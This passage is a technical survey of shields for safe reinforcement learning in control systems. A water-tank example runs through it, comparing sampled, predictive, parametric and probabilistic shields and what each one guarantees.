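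The probability that the budget reached exactly zero was about one in a million, and it stayed below three in a million with a budget of 9 or 11 units. Gross interprets this as cautious spending, but the rule for unaffordable choices could also explain it. If the network picks work that costs too much, the simulator uses the first affordable combination on its list, which is to do nothing on any bridge. The network's most common choice costs 4 units, so a budget of 10 units pays for it twice and leaves 2. If the network makes the same choice again before the budget is renewed, the bridges get no maintenance and the 2 units remain. The budget then never reaches zero, even though the network keeps choosing work it can't afford. Counting how often the simulator replaces a choice would distinguish between the two explanations.

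Gross also found that the network does too little maintenance towards the end of the 20 years. When he altered its input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The network learned to do this because a failure in the first year loses almost 20 years of reward, while a failure in the last year loses at most one year of reward and a failure just after year 20 loses none.

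A daily energy budget for the tank creates the same incentive. If the calculation stops at midnight, a learner can leave the tank at its minimum and start the next day without spare water. The engineer can prevent this by requiring the tank to end the day 40 m³ above its minimum. In the earlier example with ten hours left, the pumps would have to deliver 120 m³ instead of 80, and the energy reserve would rise from 32 to 48 kWh.

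## Shields built from samples when no proof is available

An engineer can derive the tank's safety contract by hand because the level changes at a constant rate between decisions. Many plants are less simple. For example, water that drains by gravity flows out faster when the tank is full, so the level follows a curve. If two such tanks feed each other through valves that open at certain levels, there may be no usable formula for the levels 12 minutes from now. Engineers can still simulate single runs of such a plant and build a shield from them, but the evidence for the shield's safety is then statistical, not a proof.

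### Why exact safe sets are hard to compute

The backward search for a shield depends on which states the plant can reach before the next decision. For hybrid systems in general, this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every system.

Brorholt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only when the ball is at least 4 m up. Each bounce off the floor removes a random 3 to 15% of the ball's speed, and the ball must never come to rest. Polynomials describe its flight, so an algorithm can decide whether one small range of heights and speeds leads to another, but the computing time may be doubly exponential. The question can become undecidable when the motion involves trigonometric functions, as it does for a swinging pendulum.

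UPPAAL Stratego, a tool from Aalborg University, has the same limitation. It combines exact synthesis of safe strategies with reinforcement learning and SMC. Brorholt (2022) explains in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* that exact synthesis works for timed games, whose clocks measure the time between events, but becomes undecidable when the model contains differential equations. Learning and SMC still work because they need only simulations.

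Another option is to calculate a set that certainly contains every reachable state, as the tool JuliaReach does. A shield built from such sets is safe, but the calculation is slow, and if the sets are much too large, the search may find no safe action.

### A safety game from simulated steps

Brorholt and colleagues use simulation instead:

1. They divide the possible states into cells of equal size. For the ball, a cell is a small range of heights combined with a small range of speeds. Cells 0.02 wide in each dimension give about 900,000 of them.
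2. In each cell they choose evenly spaced starting points, n along each dimension. With n = 4 and two dimensions, that makes 16 points.
3. From each point they simulate one control period for every action and record the cell in which the run ends.
4. They treat the records as a two-player game. The controller picks an action, and an opponent picks any cell recorded for it.
5. They run the backward search on this game, starting from the cells that contain an unsafe state.
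6. The shield permits an action if none of its recorded destinations belongs to the unsafe set that the search finds.

The algorithm can handle a random effect, such as the energy lost in a bounce, by sampling it as if it were another dimension, or by using its worst value if known.

A finite number of simulations can miss transitions, so a shield built from them is not provably safe. If the records contained every possible transition, the shield would be provably safe but somewhat too cautious, because the opponent can choose the worst starting point in each cell.

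### What a missed transition does

Suppose the cells for the MathWorks tank are 0.1 m high, and demand on a quiet night is between 3 and 53 m³/h. Two pumps add 1.395 m of water in 12 minutes, and each m³/h of demand removes 0.005 m over the same period. If the water starts just under 5.7 m, the tank overflows when demand is below 19 m³/h, but if it starts at 5.6 m, the tank doesn't overflow at any demand in this range.

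Suppose the algorithm simulates this cell once from each end, with a random demand. Only the run from the upper end can produce an overflow, and it does so with a probability of 32%. In the other 68% of cases, the algorithm records no overflow, and the shield permits two pumps at 5.6 to 5.7 m.

A missed transition removes one of the opponent's moves, so it can make the safe region too large but never too small. The error can spread, because a cell wrongly counted as safe can make the cells that lead to it count as safe too. The theorem that every run is safe no longer applies, and the game does not bound the probability of a violation.

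Repeating each simulation 20 times reduces the chance of missing this overflow to about 0.04%, and always including the lowest demand reduces it to zero. Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball and checked whether the next state fell into a recorded cell. With three points per dimension and cells up to 1 unit wide, it did more than 99% of the time. Adding points improved the accuracy more than shrinking the cells did. A missed transition does harm only if its destination is unsafe, and many unrecorded cells are presumably as safe as their recorded neighbours.

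### Testing the shield

Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield for the ball on a million simulated runs of up to 120 seconds. The shielded player acted at random, because a trained player might avoid most dangerous situations by itself and so hardly test the shield.

| Cell width | Method | Time to build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
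| 0.02 | 4 points | 2 min 14 s | No violation |
| 0.02 | 16 points | 11 min | No violation |
| 0.01 | 4 points | 19 min | No violation |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24.5 hours | No safe action at the start |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 hours | Safe by construction |

The sampled shield took 19 minutes to compute, compared with 41 hours for the JuliaReach shield. The two largely matched, though the JuliaReach shield was slightly more cautious. The difference would probably be larger for other plants, because the ball's linear motion suits JuliaReach.

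A million runs without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 5 in a million per run. The published table for the ball gives a bound of one in a million, which would require about 5.3 million runs without a violation. The tables for the other models give the correct figure.

Those models are the cruise control, the oil pump and an industrial converter that raises 10 volts to 15. All three got shields that passed the test. The oil pump's shield took the longest to build, at 5 hours and 23 minutes.

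The converter results call for caution because one shield that passed the test existed only because the simulations had missed transitions. That shield used cells 0.05 wide and two points per dimension. With three or four points, the algorithm found more transitions, and the game no longer had a safe action at the start. The first shield may have passed because the coarse cells made the complete game too pessimistic, and the missing transitions partly offset that error. With cells 0.02 wide, the shields passed with two, three and four points.

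Tests with a random player can also miss a gap that a learner would find. If a higher water level earns more reward, a learner may fill the tank every night to just under 5.7 m, a level at which the faulty shield permits a second pump. A sampled shield therefore needs to be tested again with the final policy, unlike a proved shield, which covers every policy.

### Filtering before the choice or correcting after it

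In the cruise-control experiment, part of the 39% saving from training under the shield might come from how a shield added later corrects actions, since several safe replacements are often available. Brorholt and colleagues tried four rules for choosing among them:

| Shield and correction rule | Average cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added later, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Added later, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
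| Added later, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Added later, learner's next preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Present during training | 6,912 | – |

The best rule reduced the cost by only 5%, so most of the loss comes from the learned policy. Training under the shield converged faster for both the ball and the hot-water tank, and the policy learned for the ball was also simpler.

Brorholt's 2022 experiments had similar results. Shields prevented all violations, and controllers trained under a shield often performed as well as those trained without one, or better. Adding a shield after training sometimes reduced performance considerably.

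### Later work from Aalborg

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the method into UPPAAL, so engineers no longer need separate code for each model. The tool also merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger regions. This leaves the permitted actions unchanged but makes the shield fit more easily into the memory of a small control computer.

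| Model | Cells | Time to build | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

The water tank is a simple deterministic system with one pump and a periodic outflow. In the random walk, a player has to cover a distance within a time limit, choosing between slow steps with a low penalty and fast steps with a high one.

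Without a shield, a learner that minimised only the number of hits never hit the ball and failed in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, it averaged 34.6 hits in 120 seconds and never failed in 10,000 runs, so its failure probability is below 0.053% per run at 99% confidence. The unsafe learner from the 2023 study needed about 48 hits, although the two models may differ in details.

The 2023 method sampled random effects systematically. To automate the process, the new tool draws them at random, so it can miss rare ones, as in the tank example. Users can set how many times it repeats each simulation. The researchers used 20 repetitions for the converter and the random walk, whose actions have very uncertain outcomes.

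A better choice of variables can greatly shorten the calculation. When the researchers described the ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough and the calculation took 5 seconds. The ball's energy stays constant while it is in the air, so the cell boundaries fit its motion better.

Brorholt also helped produce the code and data for *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds shields from learned Markov decision processes.

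### Checking at run time whether a backup can recover

Grids suit plants with few variables. With 100 ranges per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) avoids the grid by checking only the plant's current state.

Model predictive shielding needs a backup controller and a region where this controller keeps the plant safe forever, such as a car being parked or a drone having landed. Before each action, a computer simulates the learner's action for one step and then the backup controller for up to N steps. If the simulated plant reaches the safe region without breaking a limit, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, which is safe because the previous check showed that it could still recover. For a tank whose outlet valve takes ten minutes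 to close, the simulation would show whether the level stays above 1 m until the valve has shut.

#### Repeated simulation

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) extend the idea to plants with random disturbances. They assume that the model and the probability distribution of the disturbances are known, that the disturbances are limited in size, and that the plant's response changes smoothly.

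The shield repeats the simulation K times with fresh disturbances and accepts the action only if the backup recovers every time. As in the calculation for rare events, K must be large enough that (1 − ε)^K ≤ δ, where ε is the permitted risk that recovery fails and δ limits the chance of wrongly accepting the action. For ε = δ = 0.05, the shield needs 59 simulations per decision.

This limits the risk of one decision. For a guarantee over unlimited time, Bastani and colleagues reduce the permitted risk at each step t = 0, 1, 2, … to

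ε_t = 6ε / (π² (t + 1)²),

and reduce δ in the same way. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the risks of all steps add up to ε. With totals of 5%, the first decision takes 114 simulations. The 120th, at the end of the tank's first day, takes 6.2 million. Bastani and colleagues therefore expect practical versions to keep ε and δ constant, which gives a guarantee only for each step.

They tested the shield on a cart that balances a pole and on a bicycle that has to pass two obstacles. It prevented every violation in 100 runs of each task, which at 95% confidence means a failure probability below about 3%. The bicycle's learned controller nearly always had an accident at some point without the shield. The shielded bicycle stopped for good in about half of the runs, probably because an obstacle blocked its way. When the obstacles were four times as wide, the backup controlled the bicycle almost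 all the time.

The method is much faster than the earlier method for random disturbances, which gave a similar guarantee per step. With ε = δ = 0.01, it took 3 seconds instead of 33 minutes to make a decision for the cart and pole.

#### A learned model with uncertainty

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) do not assume that the plant's equations are known. They learn a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is large where there are few similar observations.

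The shield calculates an ellipsoid of likely states for each of the next N steps under the backup controller. It accepts the learner's action if all the ellipsoids stay within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup's safe region. Lowering the permitted risk makes the ellipsoids larger but takes no extra computing time. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the ellipsoids extend 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, whereas repeated simulation would need about 46,000 runs per decision at 99% confidence.

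The method still requires a linear backup controller with a known safe region, limits on the disturbances, and known sensor noise. The learned model's uncertainty estimates must be correct, and the predicted states must be close to normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the sum of the per-step risks is an upper limit on the risk for the whole run. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%.

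This limit looks optimistic. The factor of 3.7 comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, but in four dimensions, as for the cart and pole, an ellipsoid scaled by this factor contains only about 99.2% of the probability instead of 99.99%. The check does limit the risk of violating any one linear constraint to 1 in 10,000 at each predicted step, but a plant with several constraints has this risk for each of them.

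Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two learning methods that limit violations only on average and need no backup controller. The table gives the mean reward over five repetitions after training, with the share of safe runs in brackets.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
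| Car that has to climb a hill | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Obstacle course | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The shielded learner was safe in all ten tasks by the end of training, but for the cart at a target speed it earned less than a quarter of the reward that the less safe methods earned. With the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step. The robot gets the reward of 1,000 just for staying upright, so this result does not show what the learner can do.

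Violations also occurred early in training, while the model still had too little data. On a real water network, these would be the most serious. An engineer could first train the model on records of the plant running under its existing controller.

*RECREG* (2026) applies recovery-based shielding to regular safety properties. These can include rules about the order of events, such as requiring a pump to rest for an hour after an emergency stop.

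#### A margin that adapts

A fixed safety margin large enough for turbulent days is too cautious on calm ones. TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering* summarises work in which Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia (2026) adjust the margin to the current uncertainty. For a tank, the shield might keep the predicted level 0.1 m from its limits when demand is easy to forecast and 0.3 m when it isn't.

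Their shield also assumes a predictive model of the plant. Its backup approximates robust model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and allows for errors in the model. The approximation makes the backup fast enough for real-time use. According to TU Dortmund, the adaptive margin avoids unnecessary interventions while maintaining safety guarantees, but the summary gives no figures for either.

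### Three different claims of safety

These shields support different claims, all of which people may shorten to "safe":

| Claim | Applies to | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in every modelled run | Every policy behind the shield, for unlimited time | None, if the model is right |
| Safe with probability at least p | A stated period, under the assumed disturbances | Up to 1 − p |
| No violation in n runs | The tested controller, for the length of one run | Up to about 3/n at 95% confidence |

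A safety probability means little without the period it covers. A 99% chance of staying safe for the next 12 minutes is a much weaker claim than a 99% chance of staying safe for a year. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) deals with such claims for Markov decision processes. A shield must do more than limit the risk of each individual action, because a learner can take that risk again at the next step.

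### How small risks add up over a year

With a decision every 12 minutes, the tank's controller makes 43,800 decisions a year. If each one independently causes a violation with probability ε, the chance of at least one violation in a year is

1 − (1 − ε)^43,800.

| Risk per decision | Expected violations per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 43.8 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.4 | 98.7% |
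| 1 in 100,000 | 0.44 | 35% |
| 1 in a million | 0.044 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0044 | 0.4% |

If the risks are not independent, the yearly risk is still at most 43,800 · ε. A shield guarantees only that the risk stays within its limit, but the real risk may be far lower because the tank is rarely close to overflowing or running dry.

To keep the yearly risk below 1%, the risk per decision must be at most 1 in 4.4 million. The method of Bastani and colleagues needs about 67 million simulations per decision to also keep the chance of wrongly accepting an action below 1% over the whole year. At the speed of their cart-and-pole experiment, those simulations would take about five days, but the tank's controller must decide every 12 minutes.

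For a Gaussian process, achieving the same risk requires extending the ellipsoids to about 5 standard deviations, which takes no longer to compute. However, if the prediction errors are normally distributed, the tank will produce an error that large in a given direction only about once a century, so an engineer can't check that assumption with a few years of records.

Runs without a violation are also weaker evidence of safety over a whole year. A million such runs of the bouncing ball, each 120 seconds long, cover 3.8 years of play. At 99% confidence, the failure probability per run could still be as high as 5.3 in a million. A year contains 262,800 runs, so the chance of a failure within a year could be as high as 75%.

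For the tank, simulating whole years works better. If 299 simulated years pass without a violation, the yearly risk is below 1% at 95% confidence. That takes about 13 million simulated decisions, fewer than the shield above would need to simulate for a single real decision. The test needs far fewer simulated decisions because it measures the total risk of one fixed controller instead of limiting the risk of every decision separately.

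## Keeping the guarantee when the plant differs from the model

Both the proof and the simulation describe a model. If the real tank does something the model leaves out, neither applies to that behaviour, however many years the engineer simulates.

Suppose a crack in the tank leaks 5 m³/h, and the model omits the leak. At 1.5 m, with hourly decisions and an inflow of 15 m³/h, the contract C permits a supply of 35 m³/h. If consumers draw all of it, the tank loses 25 m³ in the hour instead of 20, and the level falls to 0.875 m. KeYmaera X still accepts the proof, and every simulated run stays above 1 m. The performance estimate is also wrong, because replacing the 120 m³ lost each day takes 48 kWh at 0.4 kWh/m³, almost 5% of the company's 1,000 kWh budget.

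An engineer who expects leaks can add one to the proof as a stressor. The town then gets less water whenever the tank is low, even if the tank never leaks. It would be better to find out during operation whether the tank leaks and how much.

### Detecting a leak from the water level

The model monitor from ModelPlex checks that the level in this example is at least 1.5 − 0.5t metres after t hours. With the leak and full demand, the level is 1.5 − 0.625t metres, so its shortfall below this bound grows by 0.125 m per hour.

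Suppose the monitor tolerates a difference of 0.05 m because the sensor is not exact. If it checks the level continuously, it detects the leak after 24 minutes, at 1.25 m. The controller can then close the outlet, and the level rises again because the pump delivers more than the leak removes. In other cases the alarm comes too late or not at all:

| Leak (m³/h) | Demand (m³/h) | Monitor checks | Result |
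|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | Continuously | Detected after 24 minutes, at 1.25 m |
| 5 | 35 | Only at decisions | Detected after an hour, at 0.875 m |
| 1 | 35 | Continuously | Not detected, level 0.975 m after an hour |
| 5 | 20 | Continuously | Not detected, level 1.25 m after an hour |

A leak of 1 m³/h lowers the level by only 0.025 m in an hour, and at the next decision the monitor starts again from the measured level. When consumers draw only 20 m³/h, the monitor cannot distinguish a leak of 5 m³/h from ordinary demand. The leak does no harm in that hour, but it can empty the reserve in the first hour of full demand, and the monitor gives no warning beforehand. A flow meter at the outlet would measure how much consumers actually draw, so the monitor could compare the level with a single predicted value, h + (i − d) · t/40.

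After an alarm, Fulton and Platzer's 2018 algorithm lifts all restrictions on the learner.

### Several models, each with its own proof

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, their 2019 study, Fulton and Platzer start with several models instead of one. Each model has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It discards each model that the last change of state contradicts.
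2. It permits only the actions that are safe in all the remaining models.
3. The learner picks one of these actions and updates its policy from the result.

For the tank, the engineer might prepare three models with different constant leaks. The table gives the largest supply each model permits in the example, and the level it predicts if the controller closes the outlet and stops the pumps for an hour.

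| Leak in the model (m³/h) | Largest supply at 1.5 m (m³/h) | Level after an hour with everything closed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.375 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.25 |

At first, the learner can permit a supply of only 25 m³/h, because the supply must be allowed under all three models. Normal operation may never rule any of them out. For instance, with a supply limit of 25 m³/h, a level of 1.4 m after an hour fits all three, because the amount consumers drew is unknown. Closing the outlet for an hour at night distinguishes the models. If the level is then 1.375 m, only the model with a leak of 5 m³/h remains. If it is 1.5 m, the learner can again permit 30 m³/h.

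Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the learner visits is safe if one of the models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe in every model not yet ruled out. The proof is by induction. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so it is never ruled out, and every action has to satisfy that model's contract.

In another version of the algorithm, the learner chooses, with a set probability, a safe action whose outcome would rule out a model. If every state offers, for each wrong model, a safe action that can rule it out, the chance that a wrong model survives shrinks towards zero. Without that condition, one experiment can prevent a more informative one. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, a quantity x grows at a rate of 0, 5 or x, and the learner can set x to 1 only at the start. If the learner starts from 0 instead, it can rule out the rate 5, but it can never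 distinguish the other two, because both leave x at 0.

#### When the true model is missing

The theorem gives no guarantee if every model in the set is wrong. For example, if the real leak is 12 m³/h, the most cautious model still permits 25 m³/h at 1.5 m, and the level can fall to 0.95 m within the hour.

If the real leak is 7.5 m³/h, the most cautious model is still safe. But the test with the closed outlet gives a level of about 1.31 m, which rules out all three models. The published algorithm permits an action if it is allowed under every remaining model. If none remain, every action passes this check, so a literal implementation would lift all restrictions. The study does not discuss this case. An engineer should add a rule that an empty set triggers the fallback, which here means closing the outlet and running a pump. She can also give each model a range of leaks, such as 5 to 10 m³/h,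 so that an intermediate leak does not rule out every model.

#### Changing a model and its proof together

Writing a proof by hand for each model would take too long. Fulton and Platzer therefore define model updates that change a model and its proof script together, so that the new script proves the new model. For the tank, an update could add a leak L to the differential equation, subtract L from the supply limit and adjust the induction step to match.

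Their library includes updates that insert measured values for parameters, replace worst-case bounds with closer approximations, add a disturbance, or let a fixed obstacle move in a circle. Another update needs no initial model and learns linear differential equations from recorded data, then produces a controller with a safety proof. The learned equations may still be wrong in situations the data does not cover. Because updating the proofs takes a lot of computation, engineers would usually make these updates before operation.

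#### The experiments

The main experiment is a simulated cruise control in which the car's real acceleration is p times the commanded one. The learner doesn't know p, which changes at random between episodes but stays constant within each. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, the learner with several models never crashed. The 2018 algorithm, which had one model without p, crashed 204 times and earned much less reward. The test favours the learner with several models, since one of them always had the right value of p.

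In another simulation, a car first passes an intersection and then a pedestrian who may step onto a crossing. The algorithm restores the full set of models at the start of each task, because a model that was wrong at the intersection may be right at the crossing. In both experiments, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the step from proof to running code was not itself verified. Tools such as VeriPhy can close this gap.

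### One proof for every size of leak

A short list of models is a crude way to describe an unknown number. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* instead leaves the number open in the proof. The engineer writes the plant with an unknown leak L and the controller with an upper bound L̄ on that leak:

h′ = (i − d − L)/40 and s ≤ i + 40 · (h − 1)/T − L̄.

One proof shows that the level never falls below 1 m for any L and L̄ with 0 ≤ L ≤ L̄. During operation, software measures the leak and lowers L̄, which raises the supply limit without a new proof.

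The usual proofs about the invariant and the permitted actions now assume that the bounds are correct. The engineer also has to prove two things about the bounds themselves:

- A tighter bound never turns a state that satisfied the invariant into one that violates it.
- Each rule for calculating a bound from measurements is correct.

None of these proofs involves probabilities. If the tank has a flow meter at its outlet, each hour of operation gives a measured leak ω, equal to the inflow minus both the draw and the water added to the tank. If the measurement error is η, the true leak is L = ω + η, and the engineer only has to prove that ω + η is an upper bound on L. The engineer also has to state the probability distribution of η, and the software then handles η.

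#### How measurements widen the permissions

Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average of n measurements then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and

L̄ = average of ω + z · σ/√n

is too low with a probability of at most ε. The factor z comes from the normal distribution and is 4.75 for ε = 10⁻⁶. The following table assumes that σ is 2 m³/h, that the measurements average the true leak of 5 m³/h and that the leak can never exceed 10 m³/h.

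| Measurements | Bound on the leak (m³/h) | Largest supply at 1.5 m (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 25.2 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 27.6 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 29.05 |
| Leak known exactly | 5 | 30 |

A hundred hourly measurements, taken over about four days, recover four fifths of the supply that the initial caution cost.

#### The safety budget

Each statistically estimated bound may be wrong with a probability of up to ε, so the engineer sets a safety budget, the total probability of failure that she accepts. The software subtracts ε from the budget for each estimate and skips an estimate if less than ε remains. By the union bound, the probability that any bound is ever wrong is at most the budget. The proof applies if all the bounds are right, so the whole run, however long it lasts, is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget.

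In this method, only estimates use up the risk budget. Once it is used up, the bounds stop improving, but the controller can keep making decisions for decades without adding any risk from estimation. With a shield that accepts a small risk at each decision, the total risk can keep growing.

The guarantee would fail if the learner could pick its data. Suppose it takes ten measurements, calculates from each a bound that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and keeps the lowest. That bound is wrong about 40% of the time. The framework therefore hides the measured values from the part of the learner that decides which measurements to combine and how much budget to use. It also forbids reusing a measurement in a later control period, because earlier values may have influenced the plant's state by then.

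#### Unknown functions

A leak through a crack usually grows with the pressure above it, so L depends on the water level. The study uses the example of a train on a track of unknown slope to show how it handles unknown functions like this one. The train must stop before a given point but brakes less well downhill, so a fixed shield has to assume the steepest possible slope everywhere.

The engineer gives a limit k on how much the effect f of the slope can change per metre. A measurement ω at position x₁ then also limits the effect at a nearby position x:

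f(x) ≤ ω + k · |x − x₁| + η.

Similarly, if the tank's leak changes by at most 2 m³/h per metre of water, a bound from a measurement at 3 m is 1 m³/h looser at 2.5 m. As the train moves on, the bound in the proof loosens in the same way until new data arrive.

Averaging more measurements reduces noise but brings in measurements taken farther away. The best compromise depends on the track and the sensor, so the learner can find it while learning to drive. A poor choice wastes budget but doesn't affect safety. Gaussian processes can also describe unknown functions, but according to the study, their assumptions are nearly impossible to validate by experiment, whereas a limit such as k has a plain physical meaning.

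#### Results and cost

The researchers tested the framework in four simulated case studies, one of them in two versions. The table gives the return after training, averaged over three repetitions. The fixed shield uses the same proof but never tightens its bounds.

| Case study | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
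| Train, irregular tracks and good sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, smooth tracks and noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No shielded learner crashed, during training or afterwards. Adaptation recovered about half of the return that the fixed shield lost on the single hill and 95% of it in the aircraft study. The learners with a fixed shield also received the calculated bounds, so the difference comes from what the shield permitted rather than from extra information.

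The robot has to cross a river at night over a bridge whose position it doesn't know. It never learned to cross with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. A tank controller could similarly learn to close the outlet briefly at night to measure a leak. In the aircraft study, it is unknown whether the other aircraft follows the standard avoidance rules. The shield treats that aircraft as an adversary until the data show that it follows the rules, and then permits gentler manoeuvres.

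The permitted risk was 1 in 1,000 for the whole training on the single hill and 1 in 10 million per episode elsewhere. The aircraft learner trained for at least 10,000 episodes, so its total permitted risk was at least 1 in 1,000. Three trainings without a crash are too few to confirm a risk that small, so the evidence for it comes from the theorem.

Shielding took 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step and less than 15% of the training time in unoptimised Python code. That is negligible for a tank whose controller makes a decision every 12 minutes. The four studies needed 32 proofs, and KeYmaera X completed 27 automatically or with trivial help. An experienced user can do each of the other five in under an hour. But the engineer still has to find the invariant and decide which quantities are unknown.

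### Shields that adapt to estimated probabilities

Other adaptive shields learn how likely events are, whereas the parametric proofs bound physical quantities. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield for traffic lights, developed mainly at Graz University of Technology. A learned controller sets the lights of a city, and a shield at a junction can overrule it. The state is the number of cars waiting on each road and the controller's next command.

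The shield is based on probability estimates that start out equal for all outcomes and are updated by counting what happens. Suppose zero, one or two cars can arrive on a road in each step. With one imaginary observation of each outcome, the estimates start at a third. After 3 real observations of zero cars, 9 of one car and 18 of two, they are 4/33, 10/33 and 19/33, or about 12%, 30% and 58%. At regular intervals, a model checker calculates a new shield from the current estimates. To stay finite, the model treats all queues above a certain length as the same, and that limit is raised if longer queues occur.

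This shield has a different aim from those for the tank. It minimises the long-run average of

γ · (performance cost) + (1 − γ) · (cost of overruling the controller),

where the performance cost might measure how unevenly cars queue on the different roads. Deixelberger (2021), in *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding*, a master's thesis on the same project, calls such shields optimal shields, in contrast to safety shields. After an accident diverts traffic from a motorway, an optimal shield can adjust to the new flows and reduce congestion. It doesn't guarantee that a queue stays below any given length, and its choices are optimal only for the estimated model. In the thesis, a large enough difference between that model and the observed traffic triggers the calculation of a new shield.

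#### Safety limits based on estimates

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, applies the idea to safety. The shield is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It permits an action if the learner can then stay safe for the next h steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action meets this threshold, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest.

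The probabilities come from the learner's own experience, either as single estimates or as intervals. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

Only one of the three estimation methods in the study carries a statistical guarantee. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate intervals that have a 90% chance of all containing the true probabilities. With 2,000 uncertain transitions, estimating each to within 0.01 requires about 53,000 visits to every combination of state and action. The formula divides the permitted error among the transitions but not among the successive updates, so the 90% applies to each update separately, not to training as a whole. The default method needs less data but has no such guarantee.

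A robust shield can also prevent learning, because it blocks actions on which there is little data. The learner never tries them, so the estimates never improve. To avoid this, the learner bypasses the shield in 5% of its steps and picks any action at random. For the tank, this would mean about six unshielded decisions a day. It would be safer to let the learner explore only within a proved contract and to use estimated probabilities for less critical matters, such as how often service falls to a lower level.

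The number of steps the shield looks ahead strongly affected the results. In the crossroads task, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. In the gravity task, it collects rewards near an object that can pull it in. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
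|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The shield let the learner take the risky road even when it looked ahead 75 steps. In a third task, with aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, even though the shield looked ahead to the end of each episode. The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, without counting the risks already taken, and in this task the shield mostly had to choose among actions that all exceeded the limit. Recalculating the shield more often did not reliably help. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 8.2% to 0% in the gravity task but rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task.

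*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the uncertain probabilities as if an adversary chose them from given ranges. A policy complies with the shield only if it does so for every choice the adversary can make. This protects the learner from any error within the ranges, but someone still has to justify the ranges.

### What the guarantees assume about the data

The methods differ in what they prove and in what the engineer has to take on trust:

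| Method | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Several proved models | Every visited state is safe | One model is accurate, and sensor errors never contradict it |
| Parametric proof | The whole run is safe, except with a probability no larger than the budget | The equations fit the plant for some value of the unknowns, and the measurement errors have the stated distribution |
| Intervals for probabilities | The intervals at one update are right with a stated probability | The possible transitions are known, and their probabilities are constant |
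| Traffic-light shield | The lowest average cost in the estimated model | Traffic continues as observed |

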